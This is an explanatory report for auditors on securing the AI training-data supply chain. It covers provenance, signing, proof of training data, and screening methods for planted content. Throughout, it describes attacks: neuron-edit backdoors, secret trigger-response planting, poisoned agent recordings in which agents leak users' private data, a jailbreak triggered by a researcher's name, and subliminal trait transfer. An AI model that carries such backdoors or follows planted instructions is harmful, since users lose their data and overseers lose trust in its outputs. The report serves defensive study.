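Opening a dataset can expose the company's computers to attack before any model trains on it, so the machine that first opens an unfamiliar dataset should hold no valuable credentials and should block code that comes with the data from running.

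A trusted publisher's name doesn't prove that a file is safe. In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, contained code that stole cloud and GitHub credentials whenever Python started (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*). A company that automatically installed the latest version would have got the stealer from the right supplier, while one that had pinned its installation to the hash of an older release would have stayed on that release.

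Model downloads can hide malicious code as well as malicious weights. An older model file format can run code when somebody opens the file, so the industry introduced a safer format, safetensors, and scanners that search model files for code. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that these defences cover only loading, since neither examines how the model behaves once it is running. A model in the safe format can still contain a backdoor. Safe weights can also come with unsafe scripts. The attack in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) is entirely in the model's accompanying code and steals secrets from the customer's fine-tuning data. The help desk should therefore hash the scripts along with the weights, and have a programmer read the scripts.

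A developer who verifies the dataset but accepts any checkpoint has protected against only one of the two attack routes in the report by Minnich and colleagues. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a way to plant a backdoor without poisoned data. Its researchers edited fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a model. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that the technique needs no retraining. Every record of the training data could therefore be accurate and complete even if the model was compromised.

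Banerjee ranks direct changes to weights as a lower priority than poisoned data because such changes are fairly easy to detect. But the essay's examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise until the model's error jumps. An edit to fewer than ten neurons probably wouldn't show up that way, but Microsoft found that frontier AI agents can identify such edits as anomalies in the weights. An auditor who has a trustworthy hash of the original model can detect edits more easily by comparing hashes, because any edit changes the hash.

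### Signed models and parts lists

That hash has to come from a trustworthy source. If a customer takes it from the same web page as the model, an intruder who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. Model signing addresses this by having the publisher sign a manifest of the model's files. Before loading anything, the customer checks the signature with a public key obtained separately.

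Banerjee would have developers sign both the final file and a record of how they trained the model and on what data, with verified hashes at each stage. The operator would also regularly hash the weights in use and compare the result with a reference hash, since an intruder could swap the model after it had passed every earlier check. For the help desk, this could be a scheduled job that hashes the weights on the server every night and alerts someone outside the IT team if the hash changes.

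A bill of materials lists a system's components. Software companies already use these lists to find out which of their products contain a faulty component, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. For the assistant, a useful list would name the base model and any models it was derived from, each dataset, the teacher model, the software packages and the prompt templates, with a version and hash for each. If a public dataset is later found to contain planted examples, the company can look up whether it used that version.

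Signatures and parts lists don't help if the publisher lies. A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the file, and an intruder who steals the key can sign a bad file. A parts list contains whatever its author chose to include. To find out whether a model was trained on the data its developer declared, an auditor has to examine the training itself.

### Proof of training data

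The direct way to check what data a model was trained on is to repeat the training and compare the result. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, considers such a check to ensure that developers used no other dataset, but acknowledges that checking every step amounts to training the model again. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined, and proposes a protocol called proof of training data that requires less computation.

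The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier then tests whether the transcript could be genuine.

The first test stops a developer from inventing a convenient history afterwards. Training begins from random weights and takes the data in random order, and both depend on a starting number called the seed. Under the protocol, the developer must compute the seed s from the data itself:

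s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins codes end to end, and r is a random number the developer picks so that it can do more than one training run on the same data. Changing one character in one example produces a different seed, and so a different starting point and order. To pass off dataset B as the source of a model trained on dataset A, a developer would need training on B in its prescribed order to produce the same weights, and nobody knows an efficient way to arrange that.

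The second test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the verifier computes

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the developer really trained on d between two checkpoints, M should jump at the later one and then slowly fade. The verifier doesn't have to try every example. In the experiments, which used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a 1% sample was enough to expose checkpoints that the researchers had fabricated by blending two others.

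These two tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. That excludes the third and most reliable test, in which the verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the developer's. The GPT-2 run had 18 such stretches, so retraining one would add about 5.6%. The results never match exactly because hardware introduces small random differences, so the verifier has to allow for as much difference as there would be between two honest repeats of the same stretch.

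The memory test can't detect whether the developer also trained on undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't have those examples to test. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a single stretch of training. The weights moved suspiciously far in that stretch, and retraining it confirmed the discrepancy. But the smallest addition they tried was 5%, or roughly 25 million tokens. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, nearly sixty times fewer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors and would also miss small direct changes to the weights. The neuron edits in Microsoft's experiment fit that description. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used heavily for today's agents, because nobody knows that data in advance.

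Confidentiality is another obstacle, since the transcript contains a developer's most valuable secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the tests on a sealed cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier would never see the data or checkpoints. It would hold only their hashes, which would prevent the developer from substituting different data or checkpoints.

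The protocol can therefore catch a developer who conceals a large part of the training data, which would be valuable to a regulator, but it is a poor way to look for a few hundred planted documents. The help desk can't use it on its downloaded model unless the publisher followed the seed rule and kept the checkpoints. For its own fine-tuning, the company can repeat the entire training run from the hashed tickets, because training on 50,000 short examples takes little compute.

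### What the law requires and agencies advise

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary help-desk assistant would usually fall outside this category. Article 10 requires providers to manage their training data under documented practices, including for where the data came from and how they collected, labelled and cleaned it. Article 15 requires the systems to be resilient against tampering, including, "where appropriate", through measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and pre-trained components. Neither article prescribes hashes or signatures, so a provider has to choose a method and justify it.

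The most specific official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued in May 2025 with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends tracking provenance in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, verifying hashes in storage and in transit, and signing each revision of a dataset. It also advises customers who take a ready-made model to get assurances from its developer about the sources of the training data. The guidance isn't binding, but it closely matches the five steps above, and an auditor can cite it when a supplier questions the need for a manifest.

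### A known supplier and a harmful file

The checks in this section show who supplied the data, but not whether it is harmless. The 300 tickets that end with "Mind the step!" would pass every check, since a real technician wrote them and nobody has altered them since.

Banerjee describes a public case in which a prompt consisting of little more than a security researcher's name disabled Grok 4's safeguards. The model's training data included posts from the social network X, where the researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, had published many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). There is no evidence that he intended this effect. The backdoor would have existed even if a perfect manifest had correctly listed X as the source.

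State media raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025) found large quantities of material from China's Publicity Department in open Chinese-language training datasets. When they trained an open model further on such material, its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more favourable. The evidence on Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites with millions of articles aimed at AI web crawlers, is much weaker. Banerjee found no good evidence that its content has got into training data and changed a model's behaviour. Chatbots do sometimes cite it, but apparently because web searches find little else on some obscure topics.

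An auditor can count how many documents in a corpus come from known state media outlets if the corpus kept each document's web address. The count will be too low if other newspapers reprinted the outlets' text, so the auditor also needs to search for the wording itself. Hash checks can't show whether the share of such documents is too large, because that is a judgement about content.

Provenance records make the content checks more effective by showing which sources to sample separately and which batch to remove when a reader finds something bad. They also make a more ambitious test possible. If a developer is sure it still has exactly the data it trained on, Banerjee suggests running all of it through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, since any planted trigger must be in that data. Choi and colleagues assume that running a model takes a third as much computation as training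 it, so this test would add at least a third to the computation used for training. For the help desk, it means running 50,000 prompts, which might take an afternoon. The test can fail if the model learned its trigger by generalising from examples that never contained it, and someone still has to recognise the misbehaviour.

Insiders are harder to guard against. Carlini and colleagues' defences assume that everyone who maintains and distributes a dataset is honest. That assumption is doubtful for fine-tuning data, because most of it comes from private sources that an attacker generally needs inside access to reach. An insider can also study the company's filters and write examples that pass them. If the same person then computes the hashes for the manifest, the poisoned file will pass the hash check.

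The best protection is to divide the work. At the help desk, someone outside the IT team could hash the ticket export as soon as it leaves the ticketing system and keep the signing key. The log could go to a server where IT staff can add entries but not delete them. A technician could still poison the tickets by writing bad replies for months, but those replies would carry the technician's account name. If an administrator edited the export later, it would no longer match the hash.

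However, someone other than its owner may have used the account. The intruders at Hugging Face collected working credentials, and a change made with a stolen credential looks in the log like the owner's ordinary work. When a suspicious batch leads back to one employee's account, the auditor should check where and when that account logged in before anyone accuses the employee.

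## Screening training data for planted content

After tracing where the tickets came from, the auditor has to check what they contain. Reading all 50,000 at a minute each would take one person about five months, so auditors use software to pick out the ones worth reading. The screens that need the least computation only compare strings of characters and can handle an entire pretraining corpus. Those that need the most run a neural network on every item. It makes sense to start with the lightest screens, but a dataset that passes one still needs the others, because each looks for a different sign of planted content.

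### Near-duplicates

Someone who plants several hundred examples may write a few and vary them slightly. Near-duplicate search splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measures what proportion of these runs two documents share. Comparing every pair of tickets would take 1.25 billion comparisons, so the software first condenses each ticket to a short fingerprint and compares only tickets whose fingerprints partly match.

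Most groups of tickets with similar text at a help desk will be harmless, since technicians repeatedly paste the same password instructions. The auditor reads one or two tickets from each group and looks for any group without an obvious explanation, such as 80 nearly identical replies to unrelated questions.

The search misses planted items that share only a phrase. The 300 tickets that end with "Mind the step!" concern many kinds of problems and share only those three words. The search would also have missed the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, because each combined different ordinary text with different random tokens.

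Developers often run this software anyway to save computing power, and delete all but one copy from each group. An auditor should ask for the list of groups before the deletion, because the number of copies is evidence and the remaining copy still goes into training.

### Phrase counts

To find a shared phrase, the auditor counts how often each word or phrase occurs in the suspect data and in a reference corpus, a similar collection that the auditor trusts. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used this ratio:

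ratio = share of words in the suspect set / (share of words in the reference set + 1/N)

N is the size of the reference set. The 1/N prevents division by zero when the reference set doesn't contain the word at all.

Suppose the tickets contain 5 million words, and the auditor has another 5 million words of older tickets for reference. A phrase occurs 250 times in the suspect set and never in the reference. Its share of the suspect set is 250 / 5,000,000, or 0.00005. Adding 1 to the reference count gives a denominator of (0 + 1) / 5,000,000, or 0.0000002, so the ratio is 250. If the phrase had occurred once in the reference, the ratio would be 125.

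Luck can't explain that difference. If the phrase were equally common in both sets and each occurrence were independent, the chance of all 250 landing in the suspect set would be 1 in 2^250. But a phrase that occurs only three times would have a one in eight chance of landing entirely in the suspect set, and any large set of tickets contains many rare phrases. The auditor therefore needs a minimum count as well as a minimum ratio. Counting tickets is also better than counting occurrences, because one pasted log file can repeat a line 250 times.

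A high ratio doesn't show that anyone planted the phrase. If the company bought a new model of printer last year, the printer's name would produce the same figures. The auditor has to read the tickets and check whether they share something the printer doesn't explain, such as a recommendation to buy from one shop.

Draganov and colleagues counted single words and set the flagging threshold so that at most 5% of the examples in a separate clean dataset would contain a flagged word. They tested this screen on a published backdoor dataset whose trigger was a rare made-up word. The screen caught all of the planted examples, as did a language model that reviewed the same data. On clean data, the screen wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples and the language model 7.8%.

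At those rates, the word count would flag about 1,900 clean examples and the reviewer about 4,100 in the public dataset of 52,000 examples that Draganov and colleagues worked with. If the set also contained 250 planted examples and each screen caught them all, only 12% of the word count's flags and 6% of the reviewer's would be correct. Reading the examples flagged by the word count would take about 35 hours, and reading those flagged by the reviewer would take about 71.

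A developer with plenty of data might delete everything that either screen flags, but this could remove useful examples. A word count flags examples with unusual words, so at the help desk it might flag most of the tickets about an old label printer that only the warehouse uses. Without those tickets, the assistant would be bad at answering questions about the printer.

Counting single words also misses triggers made of ordinary words. Each word in "Mind the step" is common, so only a count of three-word phrases would show anything odd. Draganov and colleagues found this weakness in a published attack dataset about Israeli dishes. Counting words caught none of the planted examples, even when they compared the dataset with an ideal reference, the same data without those examples.

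### A response that the training text never contains

Keyword search has a more basic limit. If the assistant keeps producing a strange sentence and the auditor searches the training data for it and finds nothing, the training data could still be the source.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, even though the training text contained neither. They wanted to give dataset owners a way to prove that someone else had trained a model on their data. The method works because different texts can shift a model's weights in similar directions. The researchers planted texts that shifted the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response would have.

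Researchers trained models with up to 1.4 billion weights from scratch, with planted texts making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The secret prompt and response were both random tokens, so a model that had never seen the planted texts would rank any given response token among its 20 most likely continuations only about 0.04% of the time. The largest model trained on the planted texts ranked the response tokens so highly that a model that hadn't seen them would have less than a 1 in 10^55 chance of doing as well. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

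The experiment covered random responses of one to ten tokens, so it doesn't show that the same method could teach a model something as complicated as favouring a laptop maker. But it does mean that an auditor can't clear a dataset by searching for the unwanted output. Searching for fragments of the secret prompt may work better. In the one example that Bouaziz and colleagues print, the planted text contains a few words from it, but not the whole prompt.

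The researchers' planted texts were also easy to spot by other means. Each was a jumble of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf web-text quality classifier marked every one as low quality. The researchers also inserted the same texts repeatedly, and a near-duplicate search would probably have found the copies.

### Improbable text

Perplexity, the measure of improbability that Souly and colleagues used to detect gibberish in a model's output, can also screen training data. A language model reads a text of n tokens and gives the probability p of each token in light of the ones before it. Then

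perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p)

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Random strings, garbled sentences and triggers made of odd symbols raise it. Bouaziz and colleagues report that a perplexity filter would easily remove their planted texts too, but they don't report how much clean text it would remove.

At the help desk, a perplexity filter could discard many clean tickets, because error codes, serial numbers and pasted logs are all improbable text. Tickets in a language the scoring model handles poorly would also score high. The filter can also easily miss a short trigger in a long document. For example, ten very improbable tokens might raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token text only from 20 to 22. Scoring the text in short stretches makes such triggers easier to detect but produces more false alarms.

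A perplexity filter flags text that is hard to predict, so it can miss planted text that is fluent. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a filter allowed to flag up to 5% of clean items caught only 2.8% of the planted items in one task, fewer than random flagging at a 5% rate would be expected to catch. An auditor should therefore also read some of the most predictable items.

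Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tested a related tool called ONION, which removes a word if the rest of the text becomes much more probable without it. ONION cleans a model's prompts rather than its training data, but it relies on the same sign. In 10 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. These included all four in which the trigger was a writing style rather than particular words. ONION also lowered the models' accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points, presumably because it removed words needed for the task.

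Filters that select for quality have a similar weakness. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) found that these filters remove some planted examples, especially openly harmful ones, but that the high-quality examples they keep can still weaken a model's safety training.

### Review by a language model

A language model can read and judge every training example, which takes far more computation than counting words but can catch content that no single word gives away. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the reviewing model first read up to 1,000 random examples and described anything that looked planted. It then went through the whole dataset and flagged examples that fitted the description. If 250 of 52,000 examples are bad, a sample of 1,000 contains about five of them on average, so the model could easily settle on the wrong theme.

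The researchers also told a reviewer exactly what the attack was, so it could skip the first stage. It caught all the planted examples in the dataset about Israeli dishes, with no false alarms. In another test, the reviewer had the codebook for a secret code. It removed all 1,035 multiple-choice answers that followed the code and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. No real auditor has such complete information, but a specific written suspicion can supply part of it.

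Some of a reviewer's false positives are worth reading. In the dataset with the made-up trigger word, the reviewer flagged 6% of the examples without the trigger. These counted as false positives, but the researchers said they contained other kinds of misaligned replies.

Many companies would use a guardrail model instead, a ready-made model that labels text as safe or unsafe. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) used four of these models to screen agent training data, which consisted of recordings of agents browsing websites or serving a shop's customers. In the planted recordings, the agent sent a user's private information to an outsider. The researchers added some of these directly to the dataset. They produced others by letting a teacher agent work among doctored web pages or tool results, so those recordings also contained the instructions that had misled it.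 Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Guardrail model | Added directly, web | Added directly, shop | Doctored web pages | Doctored tool results, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
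| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |

A screen that flagged recordings at random would have two equal numbers in each cell, and most of these cells are not much better than that. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop recordings because customers give their addresses and card numbers in them. (With the doctored tool results, the scoring made it look somewhat worse than it was, since flagging a bad recording counted only if the model picked out the right turn.)

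The only good result is AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate on recordings from doctored web pages. Even at that rate, more than 370 of the 1,242 planted recordings would stay in the dataset, and the backdoor began to work with 225. For the shop, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 158 of 200, and 100 were enough for an attack success rate of 97%. An auditor should therefore judge a filter by how many planted items it leaves behind as well as by its detection rate.

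These models are built to detect content that is harmful on its face, but agents routinely send data to servers. A call to the help desk's password tool is harmless in most tickets but alarming in a ticket about a broken keyboard. The reviewer needs to see the employee's request, the reply and the tool calls together to judge whether the action fits the request.

A reviewing model also reads any instructions in the planted text and may follow them. Boisvert and colleagues think this is why Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught even less when the recordings contained the misleading instructions. The drop is weak evidence because both had caught 1% or less without them. Still, the risk is real enough that no reviewing model should have access to tools or be able to delete data on its own.

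### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

A language model used to screen text may miss planted false claims because it may have learned the same falsehoods in its own training. Software can check the claims independently of the model by using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and a disease it treats. The software extracts the claims from a text and checks whether the graph contains matching links.

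Alber and colleagues tested this approach in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to NYU Langone, the team's New York hospital system, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data with AI-written medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful answers, and standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the malicious content those models produced. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, gives the method's precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five of its flags was wrong.

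The graph screened the models' answers, not the documents they had learned from, although people sometimes cite this result as a way to clean training data. An auditor could run the same check on a corpus, but its precision would probably be much lower because planted falsehoods would be far rarer there than in those models' answers. The check also flags true claims that are too new to be in the graph.

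The method suits narrow subjects with settled facts. The help desk could check its tickets against the company's equipment register and find replies that send people to the wrong floor or recommend software the company doesn't own. The method would miss "Mind the step!" because the phrase contains no claim to check against the register.

### Outliers among embeddings

The remaining screens use numbers that a neural network computes. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text or image. Items that the network treats as similar get similar lists, so planted items may form a separate group even if each looks normal to a reader.

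The best-known method of this kind dates from 2018. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed it for image classifiers, which assign each picture a label such as "bird" or "cat". It has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data. For each picture with a given label, record its representation r, the numbers inside the network at one of the later layers.
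2. Centre the representations by computing their mean and subtracting it from each one.
3. Find the top singular vector v of the centred representations, which is the direction in which they spread out the most.
4. Score each picture by its squared projection on that direction, ((r − mean) · v)².
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores and train again from the beginning.

A simplified case shows why the planted pictures get high scores. Suppose each representation has only two numbers, 90 clean pictures are at (0, 0), and 10 planted pictures are at (10, 0). The mean is (1, 0), so after centring, the clean pictures are at (−1, 0) and the planted ones are at (9, 0). All the spread is along the first axis, so v = (1, 0). Each clean picture scores (−1)² = 1, and each planted one scores 9² = 81.

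The method requires training the model first. The trigger in the planted pictures was a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, and the method found nothing when the researchers applied it to the raw pixels. But the mark predicts the label so well that the network learns to amplify it, and the amplified signal shows up in the later layers.

In a standard training set of 50,000 small pictures, 250 planted ones were enough to make a model misclassify about 90% of test pictures that carried the same mark. The screening method removed many of the planted pictures, often all of them. After retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1 percentage point of a clean model's.

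Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method should work. If a share ε of the items is planted and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, a squared distance of at least 6σ²/ε between the two groups' means is enough. To meet this condition, the means have to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the items are planted, and about 35σ apart when 0.5% are planted (250 of 50,000). The method can succeed with less separation, but the formula shows why rare planted items are harder to find.

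The method also removes clean data by design. The auditor has to guess the maximum number of planted items, and the method then removes one and a half times that many items from every label, even those with none planted. With a guess of 250 and ten labels, it removes 3,750 pictures. At least 3,500 of those are clean, a false-positive rate of about 7%.

Spectral signatures have worked less well on language models. A set of tickets has no labels to divide it into classes, so the direction of greatest spread may only reflect the difference between printer problems and password problems. Researchers have kept adapting the method, for example to models of computer code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). But when Draganov and colleagues used it to filter four datasets that covertly taught a preference, models trained on the filtered data still named the favoured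 person, country or religion in 36% to 78% of answers, about as often as without the filter. Part of the failure may be because they took their embeddings from a general-purpose model that had not trained on the suspect data, so the amplification that the 2018 method relies on could not occur.

Newer methods use gradients instead. An example's gradient describes how training on that example would change the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues' GradSentry finds the 16 strongest directions in each gradient and scores how evenly the change is spread across them, from 0 to 1. A clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so a few directions dominate. A planted example has to teach both the normal task and the link from trigger to payload, which spreads the change more evenly. Because GradSentry scores each example separately, it doesn't depend on the planted examples forming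 a recognisable group.

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, planting 10% of the examples. It caught every planted example in all 16 combinations. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so screening the help desk's 50,000 tickets would take between 17 and 42 minutes. However, judging by the published scores, over 40% of its flags on one dataset were wrong, a false-positive rate of roughly 9%. On the same dataset, an older method called GraCeFul, which sorts the gradients into groups, raised almost no false alarms but missed about 11% of the planted examples. A company would probably prefer GradSentry if it intends to delete whatever is flagged, but might prefer GraCeFul if it has to investigate every flag.

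Every planted example in those tests taught the model the same payload, a sentence telling the reader to click on a link. A simple phrase count would have found several hundred copies of that sentence, so the tests don't show how well GradSentry would detect planted examples with nothing obvious in common.

Some covert datasets pass every filter of the kinds described here. On Draganov and colleagues' four datasets, no word count or reviewer caught more than 6% of the examples, even with knowledge of the attack. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of the anomaly detectors and reviewer settings caught none. One reason to expect this is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from examples that never mention it. To find such data, an auditor has to work out what it would teach a model.

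## Predicting and tracing what data does to a model

The effect of training examples depends on the model's starting weights as well as on the text, so the same examples can change one model a great deal and leave another almost untouched. Someone reading the examples sees only the text, and may not guess the effect even when the examples are plainly faulty. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a model that trained on wrong answers to maths problems and then gave malicious, flattering and made-up answers to other questions. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from examples that contain nothing about it.

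### A preference carried by random numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models in these steps:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
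3. Throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

The student often picks up the teacher's favourite. In one training configuration, the share of a Qwen model's answers that named the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

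*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud's team tried two methods of finding clues to the trait in the numbers, and neither revealed it. A cat-loving model might, for example, write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. The team asked other language models to judge the number lists, and also showed the lists to a model in its prompt instead of training it on them. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect.

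Hadley and Gultepe then tested the explanation by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer grew 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if learned associations such as "nine lives" carried the preference. The preference seems to pass largely through accidental connections in the weights, which mean nothing to a human reader but are identical in teacher and student.

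That would explain why the two models normally have to start from the same weights. Cloud's team showed this condition most clearly in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same network. It has one output for each of the ten digits and some spare outputs that mean nothing. The teacher trains on digits, and its spare outputs change only as a side effect. The student starts from the same random weights and trains only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of noise. It then recognises digits far better than chance, although it has never trained on one. A student that starts from different random weights stays at chance.

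Li and colleagues derive the reason for a simplified case in which each network takes a single training step:

change in the student's digit outputs ≈ c × M Mᵀ × g

Here g is the change that would improve the teacher's answer, c is a positive number set by the learning rates, and M measures how much the digit outputs and the spare outputs depend on the same inner weights. Multiplying g by M Mᵀ (M times its transpose) can shrink g or turn it somewhat but can never reverse it, so copying the spare outputs can't push the student away from the right answer. If the student and teacher start with different weights, the two factors are no longer transposes of each other, and this is no longer guaranteed.

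An auditor who suspects a particular trait should also test for related ones. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how much each possible answer gained in the student. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own favourite. For example, a teacher whose favourite was emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". At the help desk, a test that covers only the suspected laptop maker could miss a shift towards a similar brand.

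Preference training is a second route. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student saw only the scores, never the judge's text. The student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 set-ups, but the effects were small. The researchers' yardstick is a shift that multiplies the relative likelihood of one animal over another by about 1.07, which would hardly show in the answers. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

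### The dispute over low-rank training

Researchers disagree about whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. According to *Nature*'s press release, carried by Nature Asia, the mechanism is unclear, and favourite animals and trees are simple traits. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of one training method.

That method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which makes fine-tuning cheaper by freezing the original weights W₀ and learning only a small correction:

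W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B and A are two narrow matrices, r (the rank) sets how narrow they are, and α scales the correction. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million.

Nief and colleagues varied the rank of the correction. The wolf preference appeared in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. It vanished when they trained all the weights. The best rank differed between animals, and the dolphin preference didn't transfer at any rank. They suggest that at some ranks, the easiest way for the correction to reproduce the teacher's numbers also happens to shift the preference.

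The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that reached 50.4% was trained and tested with the same one, which began "You are Qwen". Without it, the figure was 12.9%. Switching off the correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect, so the model's name worked much like a trigger.

There are several reasons to doubt that LoRA fully explains the effect. Cloud's team found it most reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. The digit network doesn't use LoRA. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained all of a student's weights, and a hidden preference for a word still transferred strongly. But Madl's students copied the teacher's full list of word probabilities on random text, which gave them far more information than finished replies would. When Madl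 used number sequences the teacher had generated, the probability of the favoured digit rose only from about 0.015% to about 1.7%.

Failed replications are also hard to interpret. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe, who also used LoRA, trained Llama 3.1 students that named the teacher's favorite animal almost every time.

Nief and colleagues' results are good evidence that the animal effect in open models is fragile. They are less reassuring for the many companies that fine-tune with LoRA, because a by-product of that training method can still affect their models. An auditor should test the student at the LoRA rank and with the standing instructions that the product will use, because a test under other conditions could easily miss the effect.

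### Predicting the effect before training

An auditor looking for a specific trait can measure it with the model that is about to be trained. While a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. Anthropic's method is to collect replies in which a model shows a trait, such as flattery, and replies in which it doesn't, then subtract the average activity of the second group from that of the first. The difference is the trait's persona vector, v. Adding the flattery vector to the model's activity makes the model flatter people, which confirms that the vector controls the trait.

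The auditor then scores each training example:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the employee's question, y is the reply in the training data, y′ is the reply the model would give before training, and a is the activity at the chosen layer. The dot product measures how far the difference in activity between the two replies points in the direction of the trait. The formula subtracts the model's own reply because training changes little where the data matches what the model already does. A gushing ticket gets a low score if the model's own reply would have been just as gushing.

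Anthropic tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the highest-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and models trained on the lowest-scoring conversations usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language model removed the conversations that openly displayed the trait. Some of the flagged items would have surprised a human reader, such as requests for romantic role-play, which scored high for flattery, and replies to vague questions, which scored high for making things up.

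In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) timed the scoring at 142 seconds per 1,000 examples. At that rate, the 50,000 tickets would take about two hours. Leaving out the model's own reply cuts that to under an hour but makes the score less informative. The larger limitation is that each vector tests for only one suspected behaviour. The help desk could build a vector for favouring a particular laptop maker, but it would have to think of that maker first.

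#### Simulating training with an average

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, score a whole dataset at once. They run every example through the untrained model, take the activity h at the last word of each, and average it over the n examples. They then add that average to the model's activity a while it answers test questions:

ã = a + α × (1/n) Σ hᵢ

The average should contain faint traces of whatever the examples have in common, and the multiplier α should make them visible. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on datasets that people and language models had already screened for any mention of the hidden preference. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

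| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
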